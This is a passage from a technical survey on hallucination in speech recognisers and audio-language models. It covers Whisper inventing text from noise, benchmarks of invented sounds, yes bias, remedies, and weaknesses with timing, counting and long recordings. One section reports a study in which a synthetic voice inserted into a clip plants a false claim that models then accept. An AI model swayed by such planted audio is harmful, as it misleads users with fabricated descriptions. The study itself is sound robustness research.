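The room-tone clips combine six noise levels with seven durations, so 61.9% is a rough figure. The other two rates come from far more varied recordings.

When the sound gives no evidence for any word, Whisper's decoder produces text that is likely regardless of the audio, such as a video maker's thanks for watching. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that a limited set of phrases keeps recurring. The researchers listed these phrases and deleted them from finished transcripts, which lowered the word error rate. This method can also delete a phrase that somebody did say.

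As a safeguard, Whisper estimates the probability that a clip has no speech, and its standard program discards the transcript when that estimate is high enough. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) left this filter on in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, but Whisper-large-v3 still produced text for 44.25% of 800 clips of environmental sound and 76.08% of 8,732 clips of city noise. The medium-sized Whisper did so for 26.5% and 14.5%, so a larger recogniser doesn't necessarily make fewer of these errors. Zolkepli points out that some popular software for running Whisper at scale lacks the filter.

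Speech with long pauses also causes errors. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said, and 38% of those invented phrases were harmful in some way, for example by adding violence. Invented phrases were more common in transcripts of speakers who paused for longer.

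The usual remedy in a cascade is a voice activity detector, a small program that removes stretches without speech. Another is to retrain the recogniser on non-speech clips whose correct transcript is empty. In Zolkepli's test, a Malay version of Whisper trained this way wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for the standard model, and wrote nothing for 58% of the clips of repeated speech. Part of that loss is probably because the Malay version is specialised and the test covered 83 languages.

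Zolkepli's own experiment isolates the cause better. It used 33 pairs of retrained models, and the two models in each pair differed only in that one was also trained on synthetic speech containing phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Adding that speech reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips, down from 26, but it still did so for 47.8% of a harder set of voice-free recordings, down from 99.9%.

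Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala adjust Whisper's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. They compare the decoder's states on non-speech clips that produced text with its states on clips that the filter correctly rejected, and remove the few directions in which the two groups differ most. This raises Whisper's estimated probability that a clip has no speech, so the filter catches more. Doing this for every input cut the rate on the 800 clips from 44.25% to 1.50%, but the filter then rejected 9.69% of real speech in a check on audiobooks. Doing it only when Whisper's output already suggested silence left a rate of 8.38% and rejected 1.85% of the speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) also reports a consistent trade-off between suppressing invented text and recognising real speech.

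### Inventing, mishearing and abstaining

An audio-native model can invent sounds and other details as well as words. Suppose a recording from the platform contains only wind and one bark. A model that reports a man saying "thank you" has invented speech, and one that reports a train whistle has invented a sound event. If a user asks how many times the whistle blew and the model answers "twice", it has accepted a false premise. If the user asks which microphone made the recording and the model names one, it has supplied unsupported knowledge, because neither the sound nor any reference work could confirm the answer.

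Calling the bark a cough is a different mistake, since the model has misidentified a sound that is there. Abstaining ("I can't tell what that was") makes no claim about the sound, though it is unhelpful when the sound is clear. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as a claim that the acoustic evidence doesn't support, and separates it from failures caused by difficult reasoning or ambiguous sound. A single wrong answer often isn't enough to tell which of these happened. If a model reports a goat, it may have misheard a child or made the goat up. Asking the same question with silence in place of the recording would help, because if the model still reports a goat, that answer can't have come from the sound.

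### Two silent clips

*MECAT* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of detailed audio descriptions, includes what 15 audio-native models wrote about two clips without discernible speech. Eleven reported speech in at least one clip. Audio Flamingo 3 quoted a voice saying "Thank you" in both. Qwen2.5-Omni's 3-billion-parameter version produced "I'm gonna be a daddy" for one. Kimi-Audio invented no speech but described a running machine and a drum kit.

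Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-Flash-1201 correctly reported that neither clip contained speech. Both newer Gemini models made errors. Gemini 3 Flash described a man talking in one clip and counting in Spanish in the other, while Gemini 3 Pro got the first clip right but described an urgent, hushed monologue in the second.

Two clips are too few to rank the models, and the request to caption "the speech content in this audio" implied that the clips contained speech. Still, the outputs show that the failure is common and that the invented speech can be very specific. "Thank you" resembles Whisper's stock phrases. Audio-native models often train on transcripts written by a speech recogniser, so some may have learned the habit from them.

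### When the answer is usually yes

Three of the four early models that Kuan and colleagues tested answered yes between 81% and 93% of the time when asked whether a sound was present, although half of the 30,220 sounds in each version of the test were absent. The results also depended on how the researchers chose the absent sounds. Qwen-Audio-Chat correctly rejected 30.5% of those picked at random, 16.8% of those that are common in the whole dataset, and 11.8% of those that often occur alongside the sounds in the clip.

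Small changes in wording also had large effects. Telling SALMONN-7B to focus on the given audio raised its F1 score for rejecting absent sounds by 32 points, but the same instruction lowered another model's score by 12. When Qwen-Audio-Chat was asked only for a description, 27.8% of the things it mentioned were unsupported, almost the same as the 27.4% for a dedicated captioning program. The yes-or-no questions evidently exposed a weakness that free description did not.

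By 2026 some models had largely lost the tendency. Zhao and colleagues built HalluAudio from 5,720 human-checked questions about speech, environmental sound and music. For environmental sound, 260 questions name a sound from the clip's labels and 257 name a randomly chosen sound that isn't in the clip.

| Model | Correct on labelled sounds | Correct on random absent sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.6% | 11.4% |
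| Kimi-Audio | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 95.4% | 39.8% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 99.2% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.0% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.1% | 78.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored poorly on the labelled sounds, apparently because it refused to answer many questions that had clear answers.

These tests contain about as many present sounds as absent ones, whereas in ordinary use most sounds that a user might ask about are absent. Take an invented model that answers yes for 90% of clips with a dog and 40% of clips without one. On a test where half the clips have a dog, it gets 75% of the questions right. Now suppose that only one clip in ten has a dog. Among 100 clips, the model says yes to 9 of the 10 with a dog and to 36 of the 90 without, so the share of its yes answers that are right is

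$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.45} = 20\%$$

The model would have to cut its false-yes rate from 40% to 2.5% for four in five of its yes answers to be right. Smoke alarms are much rarer than dogs. If one clip in a thousand contained a smoke alarm, only about one in 445 yes answers would be correct at the 40% rate.

The same calculation gives very different results for the models in the table. If the sound is present in one clip in ten, and every wrong answer about an absent sound was a yes, about 11% of Qwen2-Audio's yes answers would be right, barely more than the 10% from saying yes to everything. For Qwen2.5-Omni the figure would be 84%. When a system returns a probability, as Qwen-Audio-Jev does, an operator can require a higher probability for rare sounds, which a plain "yes" doesn't allow.

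HalluAudio also includes questions about what the speaker says in recordings where noise leaves nothing to transcribe. Ten of the 11 models with published results answered fewer than 9% of these questions correctly, including GPT-4o-Audio at 6.0% and Qwen2-Audio at zero. The exception, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.9%.

However, near-zero scores partly reflect strict scoring. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) had people judge 1,000 responses to HalluAudio questions. The human judges found substantially less hallucination than HalluAudio's own scoring program did, because the program tended to penalise models for admitting uncertainty, correcting a misleading question or giving an incomplete answer.

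### Questions that take the sound for granted

Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, compared two ways of asking about a sound that isn't in a clip. A direct question asks whether the sound is present, while a presupposing question assumes that it is and asks for details, such as how many times a cow moos. For each clip, they used Gemini 3 Pro to list two plausible absent sounds, such as a dog in an outdoor scene, and two implausible ones, such as beeping in a recording of nature. A language model then labeled whether each answer treated the absent sound as present, and its labels matched human judgments on 92.4% of 200 checked examples.

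The table gives the share of answers that accepted the absent sound, so lower is better.

| Model | Implausible, direct | Implausible, presupposed | Plausible, direct | Plausible, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 71.7% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.6% | 68.7% | 28.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.6% | 76.3% | 21.4% | 86.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.9% | 87.1% | 15.6% | 89.0% |
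| GPT-4 Audio | 24.4% | 84.4% | 64.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9% | 59.7% | 22.0% | 71.1% |

Audio Flamingo 3 is the most striking case, rejecting 98% of the implausible sounds when asked about them directly but accepting 87% of them when the question presupposed them. It clearly had enough information from the audio to reject them. R1-AQA accepted most sounds however the researchers asked, and it is the only model for which presupposing a plausible sound made almost no difference.

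Plausible sounds were usually harder to reject, but some of them may have been in the recordings. The researchers used written captions to determine which sounds were absent, and a person describing a street may not mention a distant dog. They kept only clips whose captions agreed, but every caption could still have left out the same quiet sound. This problem matters less for implausible sounds, and the effect of presupposing that a sound is present is just as large for them.

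In a second version of the test, the false claim came from the recording itself. The researchers added a synthetic voice at the start of the clip, saying, for instance, that it had just heard a dog, and asked the model to describe everything in the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 94.6% of the sounds that were plausible but absent, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted 38.8%. In one example, the voice wondered about a car horn before a fast blues number. Gemini 3 Pro identified a wailing sound in the music as the horn and, when asked, placed it between the eighth and twelfth seconds. A person might also give some weight to a speaker who says they heard a horn, so these rates partly measure trust in testimony, though such trust less easily explains the exact times Gemini 3 Pro gave.

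### Music is the weakest area

To compare kinds of audio, Soi and colleagues wrote 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips, a third each of music, environmental sound and speech. Half the questions misdescribe the clip by contradicting something in it, mentioning something absent, or denying something that is there. The others ask for related knowledge but include a false premise, such as an invented reference book on the mridangam (a South Indian drum) or the idea that Alberta is a US state.

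Models give free-form answers, and a language model judges each claim against a description of the clip and, if needed, web search results. An answer passes if it is supported, corrects the question or states that the model can't know. The judge's overall rates closely matched those of human annotators.

All ten models hallucinated most on music and least on speech.

| Model | Music | Environmental sound | Speech | Overall |
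|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.6% | 33.0% | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54.4% | 40.4% | 14.7% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.4% | 52.0% | 33.1% | 50.5% |
| MiMo-Audio | 86.0% | 72.4% | 66.1% | 74.8% |

The contrast is sharpest on questions about the clip itself, where Gemini 3.7 Flash hallucinated in 9.5% of its answers on speech and 73.6% on music. Every model hallucinated in more than half of its answers to these questions for both music and environmental sound. A model can check a statement about a speech against the words, but it has no such text for a statement about a drum pattern.

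The rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers designed every question to mislead. The measured gap between speech and music may also be somewhat too large. The judge receives a text description instead of the audio. For speech, this is a transcript, which is nearly complete evidence about the words. For music, it is a caption or a few labels, so the judge could count a true remark about an instrument as unsupported if the description doesn't mention that instrument.

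Qwen2.5-Omni was the best model overall by a narrow margin, partly because it often declined to answer. On knowledge questions about environmental sound, it hallucinated only 15.2% of the time but declined to answer roughly three-quarters of them. Declining is the right response to a question about who recorded a breaking glass, but a more knowledgeable model could have answered some of the other questions. The low hallucination rate therefore isn't evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni knows more.

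HalluAudio's music results are harder to use. On its 252 questions about which of two musical sounds is louder, seven of the ten models scored exactly 0% or 100%. This suggests that the correct answer was always the same and that each of those models gave the same answer every time, so a model may have scored 100% without comparing loudness.

### Why models report absent sounds

The yes bias is to be expected from training data that rarely mentions absent sounds. Captions list what is in a clip, and questions that a language model writes from labels, as GPT-3.5 did for Qwen-Audio, mostly ask about the labeled sounds. A model trained on this data learns that a sound named in a question is nearly always in the recording. Qwen-Audio's tag for "unknown" language gave it practice at noticing when speech was absent, but not when other sounds, such as a dog barking, were absent.

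Suppose that 95% of the training questions about whether a sound is present have the answer yes, so the odds of yes are 19 to 1. If a recording is five times as likely when the sound is absent as when it is present, the odds are still 19 to 5 for yes, or 79%. Yes would then be the best guess in training but a bad one in use, when most of the sounds people might ask about are absent. This would explain why a model can favour yes despite fairly good evidence that the sound is absent.

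Training data for recognisers has a similar gap. Zolkepli searched large audio collections for clear failures of Whisper and found them in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of unsorted YouTube clips. The figure was 0.41% in GigaSpeech, whose makers cut the recordings to fit the speech. Builders who train a new recogniser on Whisper's transcripts usually filter out the invented ones, so the new model is never trained on the clips that would teach it to write nothing. It may then invent text as Whisper does, even though its training data contains no examples of this.

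Associations learned from text add to this. For example, a language model can predict that a dog is likely in an outdoor scene before it processes any sound. The results for plausible and co-occurring sounds fit this explanation, as does the earlier finding that models can answer many test questions without audio.

The role of attention is less clear. Seth and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni gave less attention to the audio when answering presupposing questions than direct ones, and suggested that this makes it more prone to hallucinate. But in *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that Audio Flamingo 3 gave the audio similar amounts of attention when describing real and invented sounds in 495 clips. In one clip, the model reported flowing water, which was there, and a bleating goat, which wasn't, and attended to different moments of the recording while writing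 each phrase. The two findings are compatible, since they concern different models and comparisons, but the second means that making a model attend more to the audio may not be enough if it attends to the wrong part.

### What the remedies cost

Asking a model to reason first can make its answers less reliable. When Seth and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted fewer implausible sounds in direct questions (13.6% instead of 23.6%) but more in questions that presupposed the sound (82.9% instead of 68.7%). If the question is how far away the seagulls are, for example, reasoning doesn't help when its first step assumes that there are seagulls.

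Training was more effective. The researchers generated 120,000 questions, each with a good and a bad answer, and trained Qwen2.5-Omni on them with DPO, the method used in the last stage of Qwen2-Audio's training. When a question presupposed a plausible but absent sound, the rate at which the model accepted it fell from 79.2% to 40.2%. When the model was asked directly about such sounds, the rate rose slightly, from 28.3% to 33.2%. The training data also includes questions about sounds that are present, to keep the model from learning to deny everything, but the published results cover only absent sounds, so they don't show how well that worked.

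Another approach changes the way a finished model picks each word. In audio-aware decoding, one of four such methods that Soi and colleagues tested, the model computes its scores for the next token twice, with the recording ($z$) and without it ($z^-$). It then chooses according to

$$\tilde z = \gamma z - \delta z^-$$

where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are fixed weights. Suppose a user asks how often an absent whistle blew. With the recording the model gives "twice" a score of 3.0 and "never" 2.5, and without it 2.8 and 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 1, the new scores are 3.2 for "twice" and 4.5 for "never". The method removes some of the support that "twice" got from the question alone.

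Audio-aware decoding lowered the overall hallucination rate of all eight models on which the researchers could run it. MiMo-Audio's rate fell from 74.8% to 56.0% and Kimi-Audio's from 50.5% to 32.8%. Qwen2.5-Omni's barely changed, from 36.1% to 35.9%, because it fell from 37.2% to 25.2% on clip questions about speech but rose from 50.6% to 64.4% on those about environmental sound. The other three methods, which came from work on images and text, gave mixed results. Audio-aware decoding requires the model to compute everything twice, and the hallucination rate alone doesn't show whether the model began to decline questions it could have answered.

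Sun and colleagues instead check each sound mentioned in a finished description. Their program finds the audio positions that received the most attention while the model was writing the phrase for that sound. It compares the hidden states there with stored hidden states that the same language model produced from written captions. If the closest captions mention a matching sound, the position counts as a vote in favour. For Audio Flamingo 3 on one dataset, the program flags a sound as invented if it gets fewer than five of 24 possible votes.

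The program then silences the parts of the recording that led the model to report the flagged sounds, and has the model describe the clip again. In the goat example, this step alone removed the goat from the description but also the water. The full method therefore does not silence the parts that matter most to the sounds classified as real.

On varied clips from AudioSet, 86% of the sounds that the program flagged in Audio Flamingo 3's descriptions were invented, and it caught 66% of all the invented sounds. For Step-Audio 2 mini, only 43% of the flagged sounds were invented. These figures are probably optimistic because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers selected the test clips after seeing the outcomes. They also tuned the voting threshold, which ranged from 4 to 13, separately for each model and dataset.

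| Model, AudioSet clips | Unsupported share of sounds mentioned | Real sounds mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22.7% → 14.9% | 31.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.5% → 21.4% | 35.5% → 38.6% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 19.7% → 19.4% | 30.5% → 27.8% |

Two of the models' descriptions improved in both respects, while Step-Audio 2 mini's barely improved and lost some real sounds. On a second dataset, of household sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's unsupported share fell from 7.9% to 6.5%, but its coverage of real sounds fell from 59.7% to 54.7%. When a model already invents few sounds, silencing parts of the recording can remove more real sounds from its descriptions than invented ones. Silencing can also lead a model to invent more sounds. Audio Flamingo 3's unsupported share rose to 26.7% when the researchers silenced randomly chosen parts.

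The method needs a second run of the model and access to its attention and hidden states, which companies such as Google and OpenAI don't offer for their closed models. Audio-aware decoding needs the scores for every token, which these companies don't offer either. Users of a closed model can change only the recording and the question. Asking whether a sound is present before asking anything about it may help. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 22% of plausible but absent sounds when asked directly and 71% when the question presupposed them.

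## Long recordings, timing and several sounds at once

A model that correctly reports a bark may still be unable to say when the dog barked, how many times, or whether it barked before the train announcement. Those answers depend on relating one part of a recording to another. Several design features could make this hard. The encoder merges neighbouring moments into one vector, the input is usually a single channel, the vectors carry only weak information about time, and the backbone must process tens of thousands of vectors for an hour of sound. Researchers have tested only some of these explanations.

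### Clock times and order

The recordings in *MuLA-Bench* last from 20 minutes to three hours. The questions have no answer options, and a clock time counts as right only if it is within about three seconds of the correct time.

| Model | Facts far into a recording, or far apart | Order and clock times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 80.2% | 40.6% |
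| Doubao seed 2.0 Lite | 77.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni (first 40 minutes only) | 34.0% | 11.1% |

Models are worse at giving clock times than at ordering events. Gemini 3.1 Pro put events in the right order 59.6% of the time but gave the right clock time only 22.9% of the time, and Doubao scored 48.7% and 8.1%. Part of that gap is luck, since guessing which of two events came first is right half the time. But models also find the right event and misstate its time. When asked when a stitch count rises from 63 to 69, which happens at 16:06, several models identified the event but answered 15:57, 16:26 or 14:32. Merging neighbouring moments can't explain errors of 9 to 94 seconds, at least in the Qwen models, where one vector covers 160 milliseconds or less.

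Weak time marks are a better explanation, and *ReListen* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it. The researchers gave Qwen3-Omni 1,002 descriptions of moments in recordings of up to 30 minutes and asked for the start and end of each. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true intervals divided by the total span they cover. If the event runs from 10:00 to 10:20 and the model answers 10:10 to 10:30, the score is 10/30, or 33%. Qwen3-Omni averaged 12.3% on the plain recordings and 39.3% when the researchers wrote the start time before each 30-second segment. The model already encodes time in its attention angles, so it evidently can't reliably turn those angles into a clock time. Qwen3.5-Omni receives written timestamps but still scored only 40.6% on *MuLA-Bench*, so timestamps don't solve the whole problem.

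Models also become less accurate about timing further into a recording. Averaged over eight models on *MuLA-Bench*, accuracy on order and clock times fell from 44.4% when the evidence came in the first ten minutes to 23.2% when it came in the second hour. Accuracy on distant facts stayed between 64% and 70%.

Short clips cause trouble too. Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding of Large Audio-Language Models*, wrote 1,657 questions about which of four sounds starts first, ends last or lasts longest. Audio Flamingo 3 scored between 57% and 60%, and Kimi-Audio did about the same. Even that probably overstates their sense of time, because some of the wrong options name sounds that aren't in the clip. Audio Flamingo 3 did better, at 62% to 72%, with a short written caption and no audio. (Qwen2-Audio's scores with the recordings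 match its scores with silence to two decimal places, so the recordings probably never reached it.)

Kulkarni and colleagues then asked whether the models give the audio too little attention or spread it badly. One edit raised the attention scores of all the audio vectors, and another multiplied those scores by a constant. If two vectors have scores of 2 and 1, they get 73% and 27% of the attention, and doubling the scores makes that 88% and 12%. Of the questions Audio Flamingo 3 had got wrong, the multiplying edit corrected 20.5% and the best version of the raising edit corrected 15.8%. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, flattening the distribution worked best, correcting 20.1% against 10.1%.

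These correction rates are weak evidence, though, because a model that switched at random to one of the other three options would correct a third of its errors. Applying the multiplying edit to every layer lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on the first-sound questions from 59.8% to 51.1%, so it introduced more errors than it corrected. Editing only the best layer in each model raised the average from 55.9% to 59.1%. How the models distribute attention probably matters a little, and the researchers say they can't rule out a weak encoder as a cause.

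### Counting

Counting is error-prone because a single missed sound makes the total wrong. If a model has an independent 95% chance of detecting each bark, it counts three barks correctly 86% of the time and ten barks 60% of the time. False alarms lower both figures.

*TRACE* (2026) found large differences between models. Qwen3-Omni answered 91% of the counting questions correctly and a Kimi model 65%, while Audio Flamingo Next answered only 31% of the ordering questions correctly. In *UNICBench* (2026), many models made large numerical errors even though most of the true counts were single digits. Counting was harder in conversation than in environmental sound, which the paper attributes to irregular pauses and overlapping talk. That explanation is plausible, but the two categories also differ in other ways.

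Long recordings make counting much harder. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, planted one to three edits in each of 360 recordings lasting from ten minutes to 2.7 hours. An edit might be an inserted birdsong, a silenced stretch or a change of speed. The first question asks how many there are and where a particular one falls, the next asks what people were discussing at that point, and the last asks how that relates to the rest. Credit stops at the first error, so a guesser with four options averages

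$$\frac{0.25 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^3}{3} = 10.9\%$$

The best model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, averaged 29.0%. A text model that read a detailed caption with the edits marked averaged 61.4%, so finding every edit would close only about half of the gap between the best model and a perfect score.

Hsu and colleagues' work suggests that the models can often detect such sounds but can't keep track of them. Qwen3-Omni scored 17.2 on half of these recordings when it received each one whole, with time marks. The score rose to 35.9 when the researchers asked it about one 20-second window at a time and combined the answers with a small statistical model. Adding detectors trained on the same kinds of edit raised the score to 60.7.

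The combining step works with probabilities instead of a running tally. If candidate $j$ is a real event with probability $p_j$, the chance that it is the $k$-th real event is

$$\pi_j^{(k)} = p_j \cdot \Pr(\text{exactly } k-1 \text{ earlier candidates are real})$$

Suppose a recording contains three possible barks with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95, in that order, and the user asks about the second bark. A program that accepts everything above 0.5 picks the middle candidate, whose chance of being the second bark is 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.30. The last candidate is the second bark if it is real and exactly one of the first two is real, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.495, or 0.47, so the formula picks that one. Replacing the formula with a threshold lowered the score from 60.7 to 55.9.

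### Mixtures, several clips and direction

Kumar and colleagues report MMAU-Pro scores separately for mixed sounds, for questions about two or three clips, and for spatial questions about recordings made with one microphone at each ear. All the models here date from 2025 or earlier.

| System | Speech with other sounds | Sounds with music | Several clips | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.4% | 79.3% | 79.8% | 88.2% |
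| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | 42.8% | 21.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 62.5% | 40.4% | 32.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.2% | 40.0% | 24.3% | 41.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 47.7% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 29.5% | 36.0% | 15.5% | 44.1% |
| Ming-Lite-Omni-1.5 | 45.4% | 30.0% | 37.4% | 31.7% |
| Chance | 30.5% | 24.2% | 25.2% | 21.2% |

When two people talk at once, their voices overlap in the same spectrogram, and each vector the encoder produces has to represent both. The scores only partly support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that models can't reliably combine information from mixed sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.4% on speech alone and 51.9% on sounds alone, so its 61.3% on the two together is about the score to expect if mixing did no harm. It scored 42.8% on sounds with music, lower than on either alone, but there are only 50 such questions. These scores are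 weak evidence about overlapping talkers in particular. The English meeting test, in which a chain of specialised programs easily beat a single speech model, is better evidence. When Kumar and colleagues averaged the scores of three leading models, the three weakest skills were turn-taking, event order and quantities.

Most models score close to chance on questions about several clips. On about 430 questions, random guessing would usually score within four percentage points of 25%. Five models scored exactly 11.4%, which suggests that they defaulted to the same answer or that the scoring did, so the lowest scores may reflect the format more than the ability to compare sounds. For models that accept only one recording, Kumar and colleagues joined the clips with two seconds of silence between them. Qwen3-Omni, a later model, correctly answered most of Zhang and colleagues' questions about two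 joined commands, so models can make at least simple comparisons of this kind.

The difficulty of spatial questions has the clearest physical explanation. A sound on the left is slightly louder at the left ear and arrives there up to about 0.7 milliseconds before it reaches the right, which is about 11 samples at 16,000 samples a second. Mixing the two channels into one removes both differences. Giving the model a separate spectrogram for each ear would keep the difference in loudness but lose most of the delay, since a spectrogram discards the exact shape of the waves. A single channel does preserve echoes, which help with questions about the room and may be why some models beat chance.

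However, Kumar and colleagues didn't compare one-channel with two-channel input, so this explanation is only inferred from the design. BAT, a model built for spatial sound, scored only 23.7%, but it was also near chance on almost everything else. Two cascades that gave text models captions and transcripts scored 9.5% and 5.8%, far below chance, probably because captions rarely mention left and right and the text models didn't pick an answer.

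MMAU-Pro's main results give no separate score for its long recordings.

### An hour of audio, as sound or as captions

*VoiceGiraffe* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 123 complete recordings that average 55 minutes. The recordings are English and Chinese sports and e-sports commentaries, television dramas, news programmes and podcasts. Of the 1,500 four-option questions, 1,000 concern a single moment and 500 require evidence from two to four separate places.

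The researchers cut each recording into clips of 30 to 40 seconds. Qwen3-Omni described each clip, Qwen3.5-Omni wrote an overall description, and a Gemini model wrote questions from these texts. Filters removed questions that a text model could answer without the audio, and eight people reviewed the rest. The questions can therefore cover only what a Qwen model described, which may favour models from Alibaba, where Ye and colleagues work.

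They compared two ways of answering. In one, the model received the whole recording. In the other, it first wrote a description of each 30-second segment, covering the words, the speakers' emotion and pitch, other sounds and music, and then answered from the descriptions. Eight people also answered 150 questions each.

| Questions about | People | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, recording | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, captions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, recording | Gemini 3.1 Pro, captions |
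|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When something happened | 63.9% | 92.0% | 44.8% | 32.8% | 79.6% |
| What people said | 90.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 53.0% | 97.5% |
| Non-speech sounds | 79.6% | 64.0% | 60.5% | 33.5% | 57.0% |
| Voices | 79.2% | 72.0% | 69.4% | 46.3% | 66.3% |
| Causes and sequences | 52.2% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 36.4% | 85.2% |
| Tracking events | 61.1% | 59.6% | 56.8% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| All | 70.5% | 76.0% | 66.2% | 40.5% | 75.1% |

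The two models had opposite results. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored almost ten points higher when it received the recording itself, but about 80% of that gain came from the 250 questions about when something happened. On the other kinds of question, its two scores were within four points of each other.

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 34.6 points, and Ye and colleagues suggest that an hour of audio overwhelms it. That is hard to believe, because the same model correctly answered 65.8% of Huang and colleagues' four-option questions about recordings longer than an hour, and the much weaker Qwen3-Omni scored 51.4% on almost the same VoiceGiraffe questions when Hsu and colleagues gave it whole recordings. The cause is more likely something in how the recordings reached Gemini.

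The score depends heavily on which model reads the captions. With Qwen3-Omni's captions, it was 50.6% when Qwen3-Omni itself answered, 57.9% when GPT-5.2 did and 76.4% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The last score is slightly higher than that of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus working directly from the recordings. The highest score in the study, 78.3%, came from Gemini 3.1 Pro reading Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's captions. A cascade of this kind can therefore match direct audio on hour-long recordings, at least on questions derived from captions.

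Ye and colleagues argue that captions lose fine acoustic detail that no later reasoning can restore. The principle is valid, but their results barely support it. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored about three points lower on sounds and voices with captions, which is within the margin of error, and the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash did slightly better with captions on both.

Hsu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving Qwen3-Omni the same short excerpts either as audio or as its own transcript of them. On questions about sounds and voices, it scored 58.7% from audio and 50.1% from text. When the excerpts were exactly the stretches containing the evidence, the gap widened, with scores of 67.9% and 48.4%. On questions about spoken content, it did about equally well with both formats. A caption describing the sounds would presumably lose less information than a transcript does.

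The models also did better on questions about causes than on tracking events, which often means counting them, while people did better on tracking. Ye and colleagues conclude that models lack lasting memory. The models' weakness at tracking fits the other evidence on counting, but the contrast with people is less certain. Each human score for these two skills is based on about 200 answers, so a nine-point gap could be due to chance.

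### Finding the relevant minute

Qwen3-Omni turns sound into 12.5 vectors a second, so an hour becomes 45,000 vectors, and a ten-second remark takes up 125 of them. For those 125 to receive half of an attention head's weight, their scores must exceed the others' by $\ln 359$, or about 5.9. In a one-minute clip, a margin of $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, is enough. This is one reason to expect a model to answer better from a short excerpt than from the full recording.

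Hsu and colleagues used Qwen3-Omni, with no extra training, to choose which parts of a recording to answer from. The model scores overlapping 20-second windows by how likely it is to output that the window helps answer the question. It then answers from the three best windows that don't overlap, which total one minute.

| Input to Qwen3-Omni | VoiceGiraffe | LongAudioSpan |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 34.5% | 43.5% |
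| Whole recording | 51.4% | 54.6% |
| Transcript of the whole recording | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Selected minute | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Stretches that contain the evidence | 74.5% | 72.7% |

On VoiceGiraffe, the model scored more than ten points higher when given a selected minute of audio than when given the whole hour, so it could use evidence that it missed in the full recording. On LongAudioSpan, selecting a minute gave no gain, partly because the selection overlapped the evidence for only 69.2% of questions, compared with 88.5% on VoiceGiraffe. The model got about a quarter of the questions wrong even when it received the right stretches, so better search alone would not eliminate the errors.

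Selecting one minute also works poorly for questions about a whole recording. On 61 LongAudioSpan questions whose evidence spanned at least half the recording, Qwen3-Omni scored 55.7% with the selected minute and 73.8% with the full recording. The scan also has to run again for every question, whereas a cascade can reuse its transcript.

### Input length and accuracy

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* claims that ten hours of audio fit into the model's context, but its tests of audio understanding include no hour-long recordings. It also states that a final training stage with longer sequences significantly improved the handling of long inputs, without giving figures.

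Huang and colleagues measured accuracy by length on four-option questions. GPT-5.4, a text model, provides two baselines.

| System | 10–30 minutes | 30–60 minutes | Over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 79.2% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 74.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 53.9% | 54.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.4, transcript | 64.8% | 60.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4, question only | 41.1% | 41.1% | 40.6% |

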